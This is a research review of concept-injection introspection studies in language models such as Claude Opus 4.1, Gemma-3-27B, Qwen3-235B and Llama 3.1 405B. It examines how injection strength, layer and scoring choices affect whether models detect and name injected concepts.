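The speck of dust in Opus 4.1's answer was a single example. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues could count such cases because they showed Gemma-3-27B a plain grey image and asked it separately what it saw and what thought was injected. Any object it reported seeing was not in the image.

At layer 37 and a relative strength of 0.1, the model usually missed the injection and never reported the concept as visible. At 0.2, its best setting, it detected 44.7% of injections. It named the concept as a thought without claiming to see it on 34.7% of trials, but reported the concept as the object in the image on 22.7%. At 0.4, it reported the concept as the object in the image on 51% of trials, and injections this strong could also disrupt the required three-line answer format.

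In this model, a stronger injection can change what the answers say as well as make a report more likely. Past a certain strength, more of the answers treat the concept as part of the picture. The working range at layer 37 is also narrow. At half the best strength, the model misses most injections, and at twice the best strength, it claims to see the concept on about half of trials.

The same thing happened when the prompt did not mention injected thoughts. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked the model for one-sentence captions of 108 real photographs, none of which was labelled as containing the injected object. Without an injection, no caption mentioned the object. With the vector added to the answer tokens, 5% of captions mentioned it at a relative strength of 0.2 and 42% at 0.4. Random vectors never had this effect.

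### Where coherence breaks down

Lindsey tested coherence separately by asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether snakes have eyelids. At strength 2 the model could still answer coherently, but at high enough strengths its answers were neither yes nor no. This breakdown is not specific to questions about injected thoughts. The model also mentioned the injected concept more often as the strength increased.

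Lederman and Mahowald measured coherence at every combination of strength and layer in their grid, using 821 concepts for each. Qwen3-235B remained highly coherent at low to moderate strengths in early and middle layers. Its coherence collapsed towards the top of the grid, at strength 6 and in layers 80 and above. But strength 6 did not make the answers incoherent at every layer. At layer 35, at least 71% of answers were coherent (2,915 from at most 4,105 trials).

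Llama 3.1 405B needed higher strengths, measured as multiples of its own raw vectors:

| Strength | Detection and coherence in Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | Detection below 25% even at the best layer |
| 7 to 10 | Detection reaches at least 25% at the best layer; coherence drops sharply in late layers |
| 11 | Near-total collapse of coherence |

The ratio between two strengths at the same layer is the same in any unit, so it roughly measures how wide a range is. Strengths 7 to 10 span a factor of 1.4. The nearest strengths that Lederman and Mahowald rejected, 6 and 11, are less than a factor of two apart. If they had doubled the strength at each step, as Lindsey did, they would have tested Llama at 4, 8 and 16 and found at most one strength that worked.

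That range depends on two cutoffs, 25% for peak detection and 5% for coherence at every layer. Opus 4.1's best success rate would have fallen below the detection cutoff, although Lindsey counted a success only if the model also named the concept. The coherence cutoff is lenient because it allows a detection rate to be based on only about 41 of 821 answers. With 41 answers, a detection rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

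### How scoring moves the upper limit

A detection rate is unconditional if incoherent answers count as failures, and conditional on coherence if the grader sets them aside. Write $c(\alpha)$ for the fraction of answers that are coherent at strength $\alpha$, and $d(\alpha)$ for the detection rate among those coherent answers. The unconditional rate is then

$$u(\alpha) = c(\alpha)\,d(\alpha)$$

The invented numbers below show what this can do to a whole sweep.

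| Strength | Coherent answers | Detection among coherent answers | Detection among all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 95% | 12% | 11% |
| 4 | 80% | 35% | 28% |
| 8 | 20% | 50% | 10% |

The conditional rate, which is the detection rate among coherent answers, is highest at strength 8, while the unconditional rate, computed from the same answers, is highest at strength 4. Between those strengths, the conditional rate rises by a factor of about 1.4 and coherence falls by a factor of 4. The unconditional rate drops whenever coherence falls by a larger factor than the conditional rate rises.

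Lindsey, Macar and colleagues, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues all use unconditional scoring. The falling detection rate that Macar and colleagues describe at high strengths is therefore a fall in coherent claims, and it does not show whether the remaining coherent answers are less likely to report an injection. Their rule also affects forced identification, where an answer that just repeats the right word over and over counts as a failure.

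Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues score answers even more strictly. They count any answer in the wrong format as a failure, and their main score gives no credit for trials where the answer includes a claim to see the concept. At layer 37 and a relative strength of 0.4, 51% of trials included this claim, so the score could not have exceeded 49% even if every answer had been in the right format and had named the thought correctly.

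Lederman and Mahowald use conditional scoring. Their grader sorts answers into five classes: coherent, denies introspection, garbled, off topic and hallucination. They calculate the detection rate from only the first two classes, so it includes answers in which the model says it has no thoughts to inspect. They argue that an incoherent answer is uninformative about introspection. Garbled text is indeed poor evidence that a model failed to notice something, since the model may have lost only the ability to say so.

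But the excluded classes include more than gibberish. An answer about a speck of dust would probably count as off topic or as a hallucination, so conditional scoring would drop it. Lindsey counts such an answer as a failure of introspection. That seems right, because the model could still write a sentence but described dust instead of reporting a thought.

Conditional scoring also changes which concepts are in the sample. The raw vectors differ in length, so at any given strength some concepts receive a larger injection than others. If the larger injections garble the text, the coherent answers at high strengths will come disproportionately from concepts with shorter vectors. A conditional rate at strength 10 could then partly reflect injections that were smaller than is typical at that strength.

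The unconditional rate is the better measure of how often an injection produces a usable report. The conditional rate helps show whether a model that can still answer has noticed anything, provided that the coherence rate appears beside it. Lederman and Mahowald publish coherence rates for every strength and layer, so readers can see where few coherent answers remain. Their upper strength limit for Llama still depends on the 5% cutoff. Coherence already drops sharply in late layers at strengths 7 to 10, so requiring half of the answers to be coherent at every layer could have ruled out some or all of those strengths too.

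## At which layers does the readout succeed?

The layer of an injection matters as much as its strength. At strength 2, Claude Opus 4.1 reports injected concepts most often when the vector is added about two-thirds of the way through the model, and Gemma-3-27B does best at 60% of the way through. Two larger open models claim an injection most often when it occurs only 32% and 24% of the way through. Part of this gap arises because the studies define success differently. The rest is hard to interpret because moving an injection to another layer usually changes the vector too.

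### The peak in Claude Opus 4.1

Lindsey held the strength at 2 and varied the injection layer. The success rate peaked sharply at one layer, but each layer had only 50 trials, too few to reliably distinguish the peak from a neighbouring layer with half as many successes. The tested layers were also some distance apart, so the best layer could lie between two of them.

When the vector entered above the peak, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without recognising an injected thought, or recognised it only afterwards, as in the "amphitheaters" answer. The structure of a transformer may explain why recognition came later. Each layer receives only the output of lower layers, so the layers below an injection never receive the vector, at that token or any later one. But once the model has written "amphitheaters", the word becomes input to the first layer, so every layer can process it and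 the model can detect that it doesn't belong.

The other Claude models also usually did best in the latter half of their layers, though Lindsey notes that their peaks were not always as sharp. In Opus 4.1, the same layer was best both for detecting an injected thought and for a different task, in which the model had to name a word injected over an unrelated sentence and, when asked separately, repeat the sentence exactly.

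A third task had a different best layer. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated answer, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally called it an accident. Adding the "bread" vector over the earlier sentence made the model more likely to claim that it had meant to, but adding the vector after the prefilled answer did not. The test worked best slightly past the halfway point, and the two-thirds layer was not effective. Lindsey concludes that the model uses different mechanisms for the two kinds of report.

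Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried a version of this test on Gemma-3-27B, asking about the main object in a picture. When they injected the vector for the wrong prefilled word before that word, at layer 29 or 37 (depths 0.47 and 0.60), the model accepted the word on at most 1.3% of trials. However, the model could check the word against the picture, so it had less need to rely on its earlier activations. Tests at two layers that far apart could also miss a narrow peak just past halfway.

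### Open models on a common scale

Dividing each layer number by the model's total gives the depths below. "Joint" stands for the joint detect-and-name rate.

| Model and study | Layers in model | Score | Best layer (depth) | Rate there | Low point (depth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, Lindsey | Not published | Joint | About 0.67 | About 20% | Not given as a number |
| Qwen3-235B, Lederman and Mahowald | 94 | Detection | 30 (0.32) | 53.9% | 3.6% at 80 (0.85) |
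| Same | 94 | Joint | 70 (0.74) | 13.9% | 1.3% at 80 (0.85) |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Lederman and Mahowald | 126 | Detection | 30 (0.24) | 31.7% | 4.3% at 70 (0.56) |
| Same | 126 | Joint | 30 (0.24) | 12.9% | 0.7% at 80 (0.63) |
| Gemma-3-27B, Macar and colleagues | 62 | Joint | 37 (0.60) | Roughly 18% to 25% | Not given as a number |
| Gemma-3-27B, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 62 | Joint, without claiming to see the concept | 37 (0.60) | 38% | 0% at 21 (0.34) |
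| Five other vision-language models, same study | 32 to 40 | Same | 18 to 21 (0.50 to 0.66) | 0.7% to 10.0% | Not given as a number |

Detection works best at layer 30 in both of Lederman and Mahowald's models, but that layer is nearly a third of the way through Qwen and less than a quarter of the way through Llama. The highest layer they tested, 90, is close to the end of Qwen but only 71% of the way through Llama. The Llama sweep therefore leaves out the rest of the model, including most of the region just above Opus 4.1's peak.

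Scoring accounts for much of the difference in best layer between Qwen and Claude. Lindsey requires the model to name the concept, and by that standard Qwen does best at a depth of 0.74, close to the two-thirds depth at which Opus 4.1 does best. Llama's best layer stays at 0.24 under either score, so scoring does not explain its early peak.

Qwen's joint peak falls where the model's coherence drops sharply. Lederman and Mahowald leave out incoherent answers, and counting them would lower the rate there and could move the peak to an earlier layer. Qwen's claims of detection also may not all reflect self-knowledge, since at many layers it says "yes" just as often when the question is about another model.

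The height of Qwen's detection curve is also uncertain. In Lederman and Mahowald's main experiment, the detection rate peaked at 53.9% and was 3.6% at layer 80. Their second experiment compared the usual prompt with one in which the model had already said the concept word. With the usual prompt, detection rates were 19.0% to 36.6% at layers 20 to 80, and 3.6% at layer 85. Rates were very low near the end of the model in both experiments, but the peaks differed, and detection had already dropped by layer 80 only in the main experiment.

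Averaging over strengths can also hide how well a layer works at its best strength. In the second experiment, Qwen's detection rate at layer 75 averaged 22.7% across strengths. When Macar and colleagues injected at the same layer with a strength of 4, Qwen detected injections more often than Gemma did at its own best setting, which averaged about 38%. The two studies used different concepts and graders, so strength may not account for the whole difference.

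In Gemma-3-27B, the joint rate rose from zero at layer 21 to 16% at layer 29 and 38% at layer 37 on the 50 concepts that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used to choose their setting. On all 150 concepts, it was 5.3% at layer 29, 8.0% at layer 33 and 34.7% at layer 37. Most of the increase therefore happened between layers 33 and 37, which span about 6% of the model's depth. Detection barely changed between those layers (48.7% at layer 33 and 44.7% at layer 37), so the increase came from answers that named the concept as a thought.

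How sharp this rise is depends partly on which tokens receive the vector. When the injection began before the question, layer 37 was still better than layer 33, but by a factor of 1.5 instead of more than 4.

The five other vision-language models add little evidence about depth. Their best layers are all between 0.50 and 0.66 of the way through the model, but InternVL3.5-8B succeeded in only one of 150 trials (0.7%) at its chosen layer. Where the comparison was possible, no model named concepts more often when asked about injected thoughts than when given a plain steering prompt. Their best layers may therefore be weak evidence of where self-reports work.

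A model's reluctance to claim an injection could lower its curve without changing which layers work. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested this by training a bias vector, a fixed vector added on every trial, to encourage accurate reports of injected concepts. Adding it at layer 29 of Gemma raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and the joint rate by 54.7 points on 100 concepts not used in training, with no false positives. It also improved reports of injections at layers above 29, but the general pattern across injection layers stayed the same.

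### Extraction and injection at the same layer

Lindsey points out that a layer curve combines two effects, because each vector comes from the layer it is injected into. A layer may work well because the model represents the concept clearly there, which gives a good vector, or because the layers above it can still process the vector and prepare a report.

An experimenter can extract a vector at layer $e$ and inject it at layer $i$, with success rate $S(e, i)$. An ordinary layer sweep uses the same layer for both, so it measures only $S(\ell, \ell)$. The invented table below extends Gemma's three rates from the 50-concept sweep to pairs of different layers. The first number in each cell is the rate if only the extraction layer matters, and the second is the rate if only the injection layer matters.

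| Extraction layer | Injected at layer 21 | Injected at layer 29 | Injected at layer 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 16% | 0% / 38% |
| 29 | 16% / 0% | 16% / 16% | 16% / 38% |
| 37 | 38% / 0% | 38% / 16% | 38% / 38% |

The ordinary sweep measures only the diagonal, where each vector is injected at the layer it came from, and both explanations predict 0%, 16% and 38% there. Their predictions differ off the diagonal. For example, if a vector from layer 37 succeeds when injected at layer 21, then the original failure at layer 21 came from the layer 21 vector.

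In the full experiment, a researcher would extract a vector for each concept at every layer and inject each vector at every layer. Raw vectors grow with depth, so the researcher would need to rescale them to the same relative strength. The researcher would also need to check that each vector keeps its meaning when injected at a different layer, because a direction that stands for "bread" at layer 21 may stand for something else at layer 37. One way to check is to add the "bread" vector at the new layer while the model writes ordinary text and see whether the model starts writing about bread.

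Lindsey, Macar and colleagues, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues all extract and inject at the same layer in their main sweeps, so their curves cover only cases where the two layers match. Testing different layers is technically feasible, since Patchscopes, the method of copying an activation from one prompt into another, already allows the source and destination layers to differ.

Existing results partly separate the two explanations. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues made a second set of concept vectors from pictures and added them to the same answer tokens as the vectors made from text. At layer 29, the joint rate was 6.7% with picture vectors and 5.3% with text vectors. At layer 37, it was 4.7% with picture vectors and 34.7% with text vectors. Injecting at layer 37 is therefore not enough without a suitable vector.

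Some of the failures in early layers may also come from the vectors themselves. Each vector is taken from the last token of a prompt such as "Tell me about bread", and that token must first pick up information about "bread" from an earlier one. At layer 21 of Gemma, the average raw concept vector is less than 2% as long as the activation, compared with nearly 8% at layer 37, so the choice of word has apparently made little difference to the last token by layer 21. Rescaling the vector makes it longer but doesn't add information about the concept.

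Detection also depends on the layers above the injection. Macar and colleagues disabled one component at a time in those layers by replacing its output with its average output from runs without an injection. The feed-forward block of layer 45, which processes each token separately, mattered most for injections at both layer 29 and layer 37. Replacing its output reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2% for injections at layer 37. An injection above layer 45 bypasses this block unless the model writes the concept word and then reads it back.

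Too little remaining processing explains Gemma's decline above layer 37 better than poor vectors do. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues compared each concept's picture vector with all the text vectors. The closest text vector was for the same concept in 33% of cases at layer 37 and 67% at layer 53, so the two kinds of vector match better in later layers. Macar and colleagues also found that forced identification improves towards the late layers. The concept seems to be available there, but an injection that late leaves the model few layers to turn it into a claim of detection.

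An experiment with image tokens shows more clearly that an injection can come too late. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added picture vectors to the tokens that represent an image. The model reported seeing the concept when they injected at layers 5 to 21, but not at layers 29 or 37. In a separate test, they replaced the activations for a real image with those for a grey one from a chosen layer upwards. The results indicated that the text tokens read the relevant image information between layers 15 and 25, so a concept added to the image tokens after that is unlikely to affect the answer. This limit applies to image tokens and does not set the upper limit for injections into the answer itself.

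### A proposed range for reportable content

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied the layers in another way. Their Anthropic study looks for a "workspace", a small set of internal representations that the model can report and use in several kinds of reasoning. To find it, they developed the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that estimates which words an activation tends to make the model say, now or later:

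$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The derivative measures how a small change at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ affects the final activation at the same token or a later one, $t'$. The matrix $J_\ell$ averages these effects over many texts. The lens uses $J_\ell$ in place of all the layers above $\ell$, then converts the result into word probabilities as usual.

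In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens gave mostly uninterpretable words in the first third of the model. Between depths of about 0.38 and 0.92, it picked out abstract concepts that persisted across neighbouring tokens. Above that, it mostly gave the word the model was about to write.

The lower boundary also appeared in a test that did not use the lens. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors for two country names in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation shifted gradually from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From a depth of about 0.38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. They acknowledge, however, that earlier layers may hold reportable content in a form their lens cannot read.

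Gemma's joint success begins between depths of 0.34 and 0.47, and the joint peaks for Gemma, Opus 4.1 and Qwen lie between 0.60 and 0.74, inside the proposed range. The early detection peaks in Qwen and Llama lie below the range, but they do not contradict the proposal, because a vector added at a depth of 0.24 still passes through the whole range. An injection above 0.92 would reach only the layers that determine the next word, which fits Lindsey's observation that late injections can make the model mention a concept without recognising it.

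However, the range is too broad to explain the narrow peaks. It covers more than half of Sonnet 4.5's layers, while most of Gemma's increase happens over four. It also comes from measurements of activations, not a sweep of injection layers. Sonnet 4.5 came out after Lindsey's experiments, so the comparison is between different models. Sweeping the injection layer in Sonnet 4.5 would test whether reports succeed throughout the proposed range or only in a small part of it.

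## Do different readouts succeed over the same range?

The best strength and layer depend on what the experimenter asks the model to do. Gemma-3-27B claims an injection most often when the vector enters in the middle layers. If the experimenter writes that claim into the model's response, the model names the concept best when the vector enters near the end. In Qwen3-235B, the best layer for detecting an injection is 40 layers away from the best layer for both detecting it and naming the concept. The range and the meaning of a success also change when the experimenter gives the model a list of options, asks it about strength or reads the activation directly.

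### Detection without naming

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* measured detection and forced identification in Gemma for the same 500 concepts at each injection layer. The two rates peaked at different layers, and they correlated across concepts only when the injection was in the mid-to-late layers. At earlier layers, the concepts the model detected most often were not the ones it identified most often.

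Macar and colleagues then found internal features that push the model towards answering "No", and reset them to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, a loss of three quarters, while forced identification fell from 57.7% to 46.2%, a loss of one fifth. The drop in detection is partly expected, because the features were selected for promoting "No". The identification result is more informative, because the model could still name the concept at most of its original rate without the feature changes that detection depends on.

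In Qwen, the rate of both detecting an injection and naming its concept was at most 13.9% at any layer. At layer 30, the model claimed an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers, but at most 26% of those claims can have included the right concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that the model detects that something has happened but not what. They argue that it names the right concept only because the vector steers its output toward that concept.

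Lederman and Mahowald's first argument comes from the wrong guesses, three quarters of which were "apple". Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when told to "Name a word", so it looks like a default answer. The remaining wrong guesses were also more concrete and more positive in tone than the injected concepts. A model with partial access to "bread" might sometimes say "cake". However, Lederman and Mahowald told their grader to be extremely lenient about correctness, so it may have marked some near misses as correct. The wrong guesses would then exclude the answers that suggest partial access.

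In a second experiment, they replaced the model's scripted "Ok." with the concept word, such as "Bread." The model never claimed an injection on control trials, so the odd reply alone did not trigger a claim. With an injection, the word helped naming more than detection at every layer in both models. In Llama 3.1 405B at layer 40, detection rose from 28.7% to 36.5% and the joint rate from 8.1% to 17.4%, so the share of claims with the right concept rose from 28% to 48%. Some of this improvement is expected, because the model could read the answer in its own earlier message. But if detection depended on identifying the concept first, the word should have helped detection about as much as naming.

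Stopping the injection before the answer also affected the two readouts differently. It cut Qwen's mentions of the concept at the higher layers but barely changed detection. Mentions did not fall significantly at layers 20 to 40, which include the layer where Qwen detects injections most often, so some information about the concept must remain in the stored results for earlier tokens. Lederman and Mahowald respond to similar evidence by arguing that an effect can persist without the model recognising it.

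Correct names also came later in the answer than wrong ones. For injections at layers 20 to 35, wrong names first appeared after about 12 words on average. Correct names appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 for injections at layer 35. In many answers, the claim of detection was clear from the first token. Because the vector was present throughout the answer, the later names could come from its accumulated effect on the text. Lindsey also saw Claude Opus 4.1 report an injection before the concept had affected its output, though in the examples given it went on to name the concept correctly.

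Together, these experiments are good evidence that detection and naming are at least partly separate in Qwen and Gemma, but weaker evidence that detection carries no information about content.

The separation could also explain why the joint rate sometimes has a narrow peak. Suppose that over three successive layers, detection falls from 50% to 45% to 20%, while the share of claims that name the right concept rises from 10% to 60% to 80%. The joint rate is then 5%, 27% and 16%. Both rates are reasonably high only at the middle layer, although each is higher at another layer. The change from the first layer to the second resembles what happens in Gemma between layers 33 and 37, where detection hardly changes but the joint rate more than quadruples.

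### Choosing from a list

Giving Llama 3.1 8B a list of options did not widen the working range in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025), the first version of *Detecting the Disturbance*, even though a list spares the model from having to find the right word. With Lindsey's open question, the model detected and named the concept on 20% of trials at its best setting, layer 15 and strength 9. Its best score was 18.2% when it had to pick the concept from ten options (10% by guessing) and 55.6% with two options (50% by guessing).

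Those scores seem to come from only about ten trials each (2 of 11 and 5 of 9), too few to distinguish them from guessing. More oddly, the model averaged 24.2% with two options and 2.3% with ten across all settings, far worse than if it had picked letters at random.

The scoring may explain Llama's low averages. Every answer also had to pass a coherence check, and one criterion was whether the answer described a mental state. But answers were supposed to be a single letter, so a correct "B" could have failed. The low averages are therefore poor evidence that Llama lacks the information. Reporting how many answers were valid letters, and how many of those were right, would show whether the scoring is responsible.

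Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoid the problem by reading the probability of each digit directly. With the best of their 24 prompts, the mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice was 1.66 bits. A readout that sorted the nine concepts into three equal groups without error, but could not distinguish concepts within a group, would score 1.58 bits.

Accuracy varied widely between concepts. The model chose "programming" on 99.9% of the trials where it was injected, "death" on 89% and "truth" on 86%, but never correctly chose "cats" or "bread". A bad vector probably doesn't explain the failure with cats, since adding the cat vector during generation made the model write about cats. An experimenter who tested only concrete nouns might have concluded that the readout did not work at all.

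The score of 1.66 bits also comes from a logit lens at layer 62 of 64. The information drops in the last layers, so the lens readout is not quite the choice the model would have written.

Choosing the concept and detecting the injection were again different abilities. Across the 24 prompts, mutual information rose with the rate of "yes" on injected trials (a correlation of 0.68). But the prompt with the highest mutual information had only chance accuracy on the yes-or-no question. This is possible because accuracy also depends on false positives, which the rate of "yes" on injected trials doesn't include. In two larger models, mutual information had no significant correlation even with the rate of "yes".

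Including the right option can matter just as much for a readout that never asks the model for a report. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, built a lens that proposes phrases and then scores them against an activation. They used it to look for intermediate concepts that a model needs to complete a sentence, such as "black hole" for the completion "event horizon". The lens ranked the right concept in its top ten for 23.1% to 61.9% of sentences, depending on the model and the version of the lens. When they added the right concept to the candidates, that rose to 80.2% to 98.8%. A forced-choice score and an open naming score at the same setting therefore measure different things, even after correcting for chance.

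### Asking how strong the injection is

Hahami and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B to classify the injection as weak, moderate, strong or very strong. They report up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing, and conclude that the model can sense the strength of an injection better than its content.

The 70% does not support that conclusion by itself. It comes from layer 18 at strength 9, and every injection at strength 9 counts as "moderate". A model that always answered "moderate" would score 100% there and zero at strengths in the other three classes. Over all the settings tested, accuracy was 18.3%, below chance. Llama did not always give the same label. In one published answer, it correctly called an injection at strength 16 "very strong". But showing that it detects strength would require comparing how often it answers "moderate" at strength 9 and at other strengths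 in the same layer, or measuring the mutual information between the true and reported classes, which is zero for a constant answer.

A better design varies the strength within each test and teaches the scale by example. The experimenter injects different concepts at different strengths and writes the matching label, such as "low" or "high", as the model's answer. The model then has to label the strength at which a new concept is injected. To make the labels comparable, the experimenter sets the strengths as multiples of the largest injection at which the model can still do simple sums, measured separately for each concept and layer.

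With enough examples, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B assign one of three strength labels almost perfectly, where guessing would be right a third of the time. They also give sensible labels to intermediate strengths that had no examples, so they have some usable signal that varies with strength. Three other models learn the labels less well and do not extend them to new strengths. Because the examples show which label goes with which strength, these results do not mean that Gemma-4-31B or Qwen3-32B would describe an injection as strong if asked without examples.

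The readout that tests whether a model can judge steering strength cannot have a working range in the same sense as the others, because the test has to include several strengths. A single strength may be enough to test whether a model can name "bread".

### Probabilities that move before the answer does

A sampled answer is either "yes" or "no", but the probability of "yes" can change by any amount. The invented numbers below show how much these two readouts can differ. Without an injection, the model answers "yes" with probability 0.2%, and each unit of injection strength adds 1.5 to the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

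| Strength | Log-odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" | Expected "yes" answers in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.2 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1 | −4.7 | 0.9% | 0.4 |
| 2 | −3.2 | 3.9% | 1.9 |
| 3 | −1.7 | 15% | 7.6 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 45% | 22 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 78% | 39 |

If the model always writes the more probable answer, its answer doesn't change until between strengths 4 and 5. If the experimenter samples 50 answers at strength 1, they will most likely see no "yes". But the log-odds of "yes" change as much between strengths 0 and 1 as between 4 and 5. A working range that starts at the first measurable change in probability can therefore begin well below one that starts at the first changed answer. In real models, such changes in probability sometimes appear in the middle layers even when the model writes a denial.

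*Introspection or entropy?*, a replication on 14 open models, argues that differences in logits (the scores behind the probabilities) are a cleaner test than answer rates. One reason is that the change in an answer rate depends heavily on its starting point. Adding 1.5 to the log-odds raises a probability from 0.2% to about 0.9%, or from 30% to 66%. Two questions could therefore respond equally to an injection in log-odds but show very different changes in answer rates.

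Graded measures also help choose between settings. When two settings gave the right position equally often, Zou and colleagues preferred the one with the higher average probability for that position.

For the concept word itself, a rise in probability is easy to get and hard to interpret. Adding a "bread" vector should make "bread" more likely in almost any text. An experimenter could subtract the rise under a prompt that merely asks for a word:

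$$\Delta_{\text{extra}} = \Delta_{\text{asked about the injection}} - \Delta_{\text{asked for any word}}$$

A positive difference would show that the question about the injection matters, but not that the model had noticed anything, since the two prompts differ in other ways. Words such as "amphitheaters", which many models split into several tokens, need extra care because the probability of the first token may include other words that begin with the same token.

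No published sweep of strength and layer seems to test reports of an injected concept using the target word's log-probability. The nearest match is *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, which measures how steering changes next-token probabilities but doesn't ask the model about an injection. It finds that as strength increases, some tokens become more likely and then less likely again, while others dominate at high strengths. When steering is applied to early layers, the tokens that become more likely are less often related to the concept. So even a graded measure can stop working above some strength, and a strong injection at early layers may promote words unrelated to the concept.

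### Reading the activation without asking for a report

With Patchscopes, the model also writes the answer, but it only has to describe what a copied activation means. It does not have to detect anything unusual or connect the vector with its own earlier state. A correct answer shows that the activation carries the concept in a form the model can put into words.

This method works over its own narrow range of strengths. *Self-explaining SAE features* (Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues, 2024) applied it to features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations into more interpretable directions. At low strengths, the model gave many contradictory explanations. At high strengths, it gave generic ones, such as a word or phrase that refers to something specific. As strength increased, a later activation pointed more closely along the original feature, even past the strength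 that gave the best explanation. A poor explanation at high strength therefore does not mean that the feature has disappeared from the activations.

*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to concept vectors like Lindsey's. The researchers made vectors for 49,637 Wikipedia topics at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, placed each one in the input to the first layer, and asked the model what it meant. They then checked which topic was closest to the model's description. When they tried six strengths per vector and kept the best result, the plain method found the right topic 1.3% of the time, which is hundreds of times better than guessing but nearly useless as a readout.

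Pepper and colleagues then trained an adapter, a small transformation applied to the vector before it enters the model. This raised the success rate on topics outside the training set to 93.7% without changing the model. Nearly all the vectors therefore contained the information, but the plain method had failed to present it in a form the model could use. So a failed Patchscopes reading is weak evidence that a concept is absent. A successful reading can also mislead. Gong and colleagues cite earlier work in which familiar word associations overrode the information in the activation.

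Pepper and colleagues still do not test concept injection as defined here, because they decode the concept vector by itself, taken from one layer, whereas an injection adds it to the activation for some other text. No published study seems to have injected concepts over a grid of strengths and layers and read them back with Patchscopes. It would be useful to do this while also asking the model the usual question. If Patchscopes recovered "bread" at a setting where the model denied any injection, the denial could not be due to a lack of information.

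Rubin and colleagues compared a linear probe with the model's own answer as ways of locating an injection. They trained the probe, a simple classifier outside the model, to predict from one activation which of nine sentences had received the vector. They tested both on the same trials, injecting the vector at layer 0 and at four times the typical activation length. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is chance. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. The probe therefore worked at this strength and layer much earlier in training than the model's own answer did.

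The probe reached 37.2% even on the untrained network, whose weights were random. Such a network has learned nothing about language or itself, so a probe's success is very weak evidence of what a model can report. The probe also learned from 288 labelled trials, while the model answered without examples.

### What a success at one setting means

The table sets out how much a success supports when it beats the appropriate chance or control rate.

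| Readout | Where it has worked | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Middle layers in Gemma; about a third of the way through Qwen3-235B | The injection changes the answer to a question about injections | Whether the model has any information about the concept |
| Detection and naming | Layer 37 in Gemma; layer 70 in Qwen3-235B | The model both claims an injection and produces the right word | Whether the word comes from recognition or from the vector's push on the text |
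| Forced identification | Improves towards late layers in Gemma | The vector can determine the word after a written "yes" | Whether the model would have claimed an injection |
| Choice from a list | One strength and layer band in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B; near chance in Llama 3.1 8B | The model can match some trace of the injection to the right option | Whether it would find the concept without the list, or notice the injection |
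| Strength label | Several strengths, after examples, in Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B | Some signal that the model can use varies with strength | Whether it can name the concept, or judge strength without examples |
| Target log-probability | No sweep for reports of injected concepts | The injection makes the concept word more likely | Whether the written answer changes, and whether the question about the injection matters |
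| Patchscopes | No sweep for injected concepts; narrow strength range for other vectors | The activation carries the concept in a form that the model can describe | Whether the model can report the concept when asked about its own state |
| Linear probe | Sentence location in OLMo 3 32B, to some extent even before training | An outside classifier can recover the information | Whether the model uses that information in any answer |

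## Why does the readout fail when the injection is too weak or too strong?

Weak and strong injections fail for different reasons. At low strengths, the model often carries a trace of the injection that favours "yes", but other components that favour "no" outweigh it. At high strengths, the trace is probably still there, but the injected vector crowds out the information the model needs to write an answer. Researchers have attributed much of the low-strength failure to particular components of Gemma-3-27B, and they can partly reverse it. The explanation of the high-strength failure relies more on arithmetic and on experiments with ordinary steering.

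### A denial can hide a signal

With the simplest prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B almost always answers "no", and an injection barely changes this. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the logit lens to each layer at the point where the model is about to answer. They had injected the vectors at layers 21 to 42, but a difference between injected and control trials appeared only at about layer 48. It was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the lens gave "yes" a probability close to 100% on injected trials. The difference dropped sharply in the last two or three of the 64 layers.

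The lens is unlikely to be picking up the injected vector itself, because the vector was present only during an earlier exchange and there is no obvious reason why a "cat" vector would favour the word "yes". Two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, show the same late drop.

Lederman and Mahowald looked for hidden signals in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using only trials on which the model coherently denied an injection. At each layer, they divided the probability of "yes" by the probability of "no". This ratio was far higher than on control trials in the middle layers, then fell again in the late layers. The size of the rise is uncertain, because they report it as often 10 to 1,000 times in the main text but a million to a trillion times in an appendix. Even a very large rise can leave "no" more likely than "yes". For example, if the ratio goes from one in a million to one in a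 thousand, the model still answers "no" almost every time.

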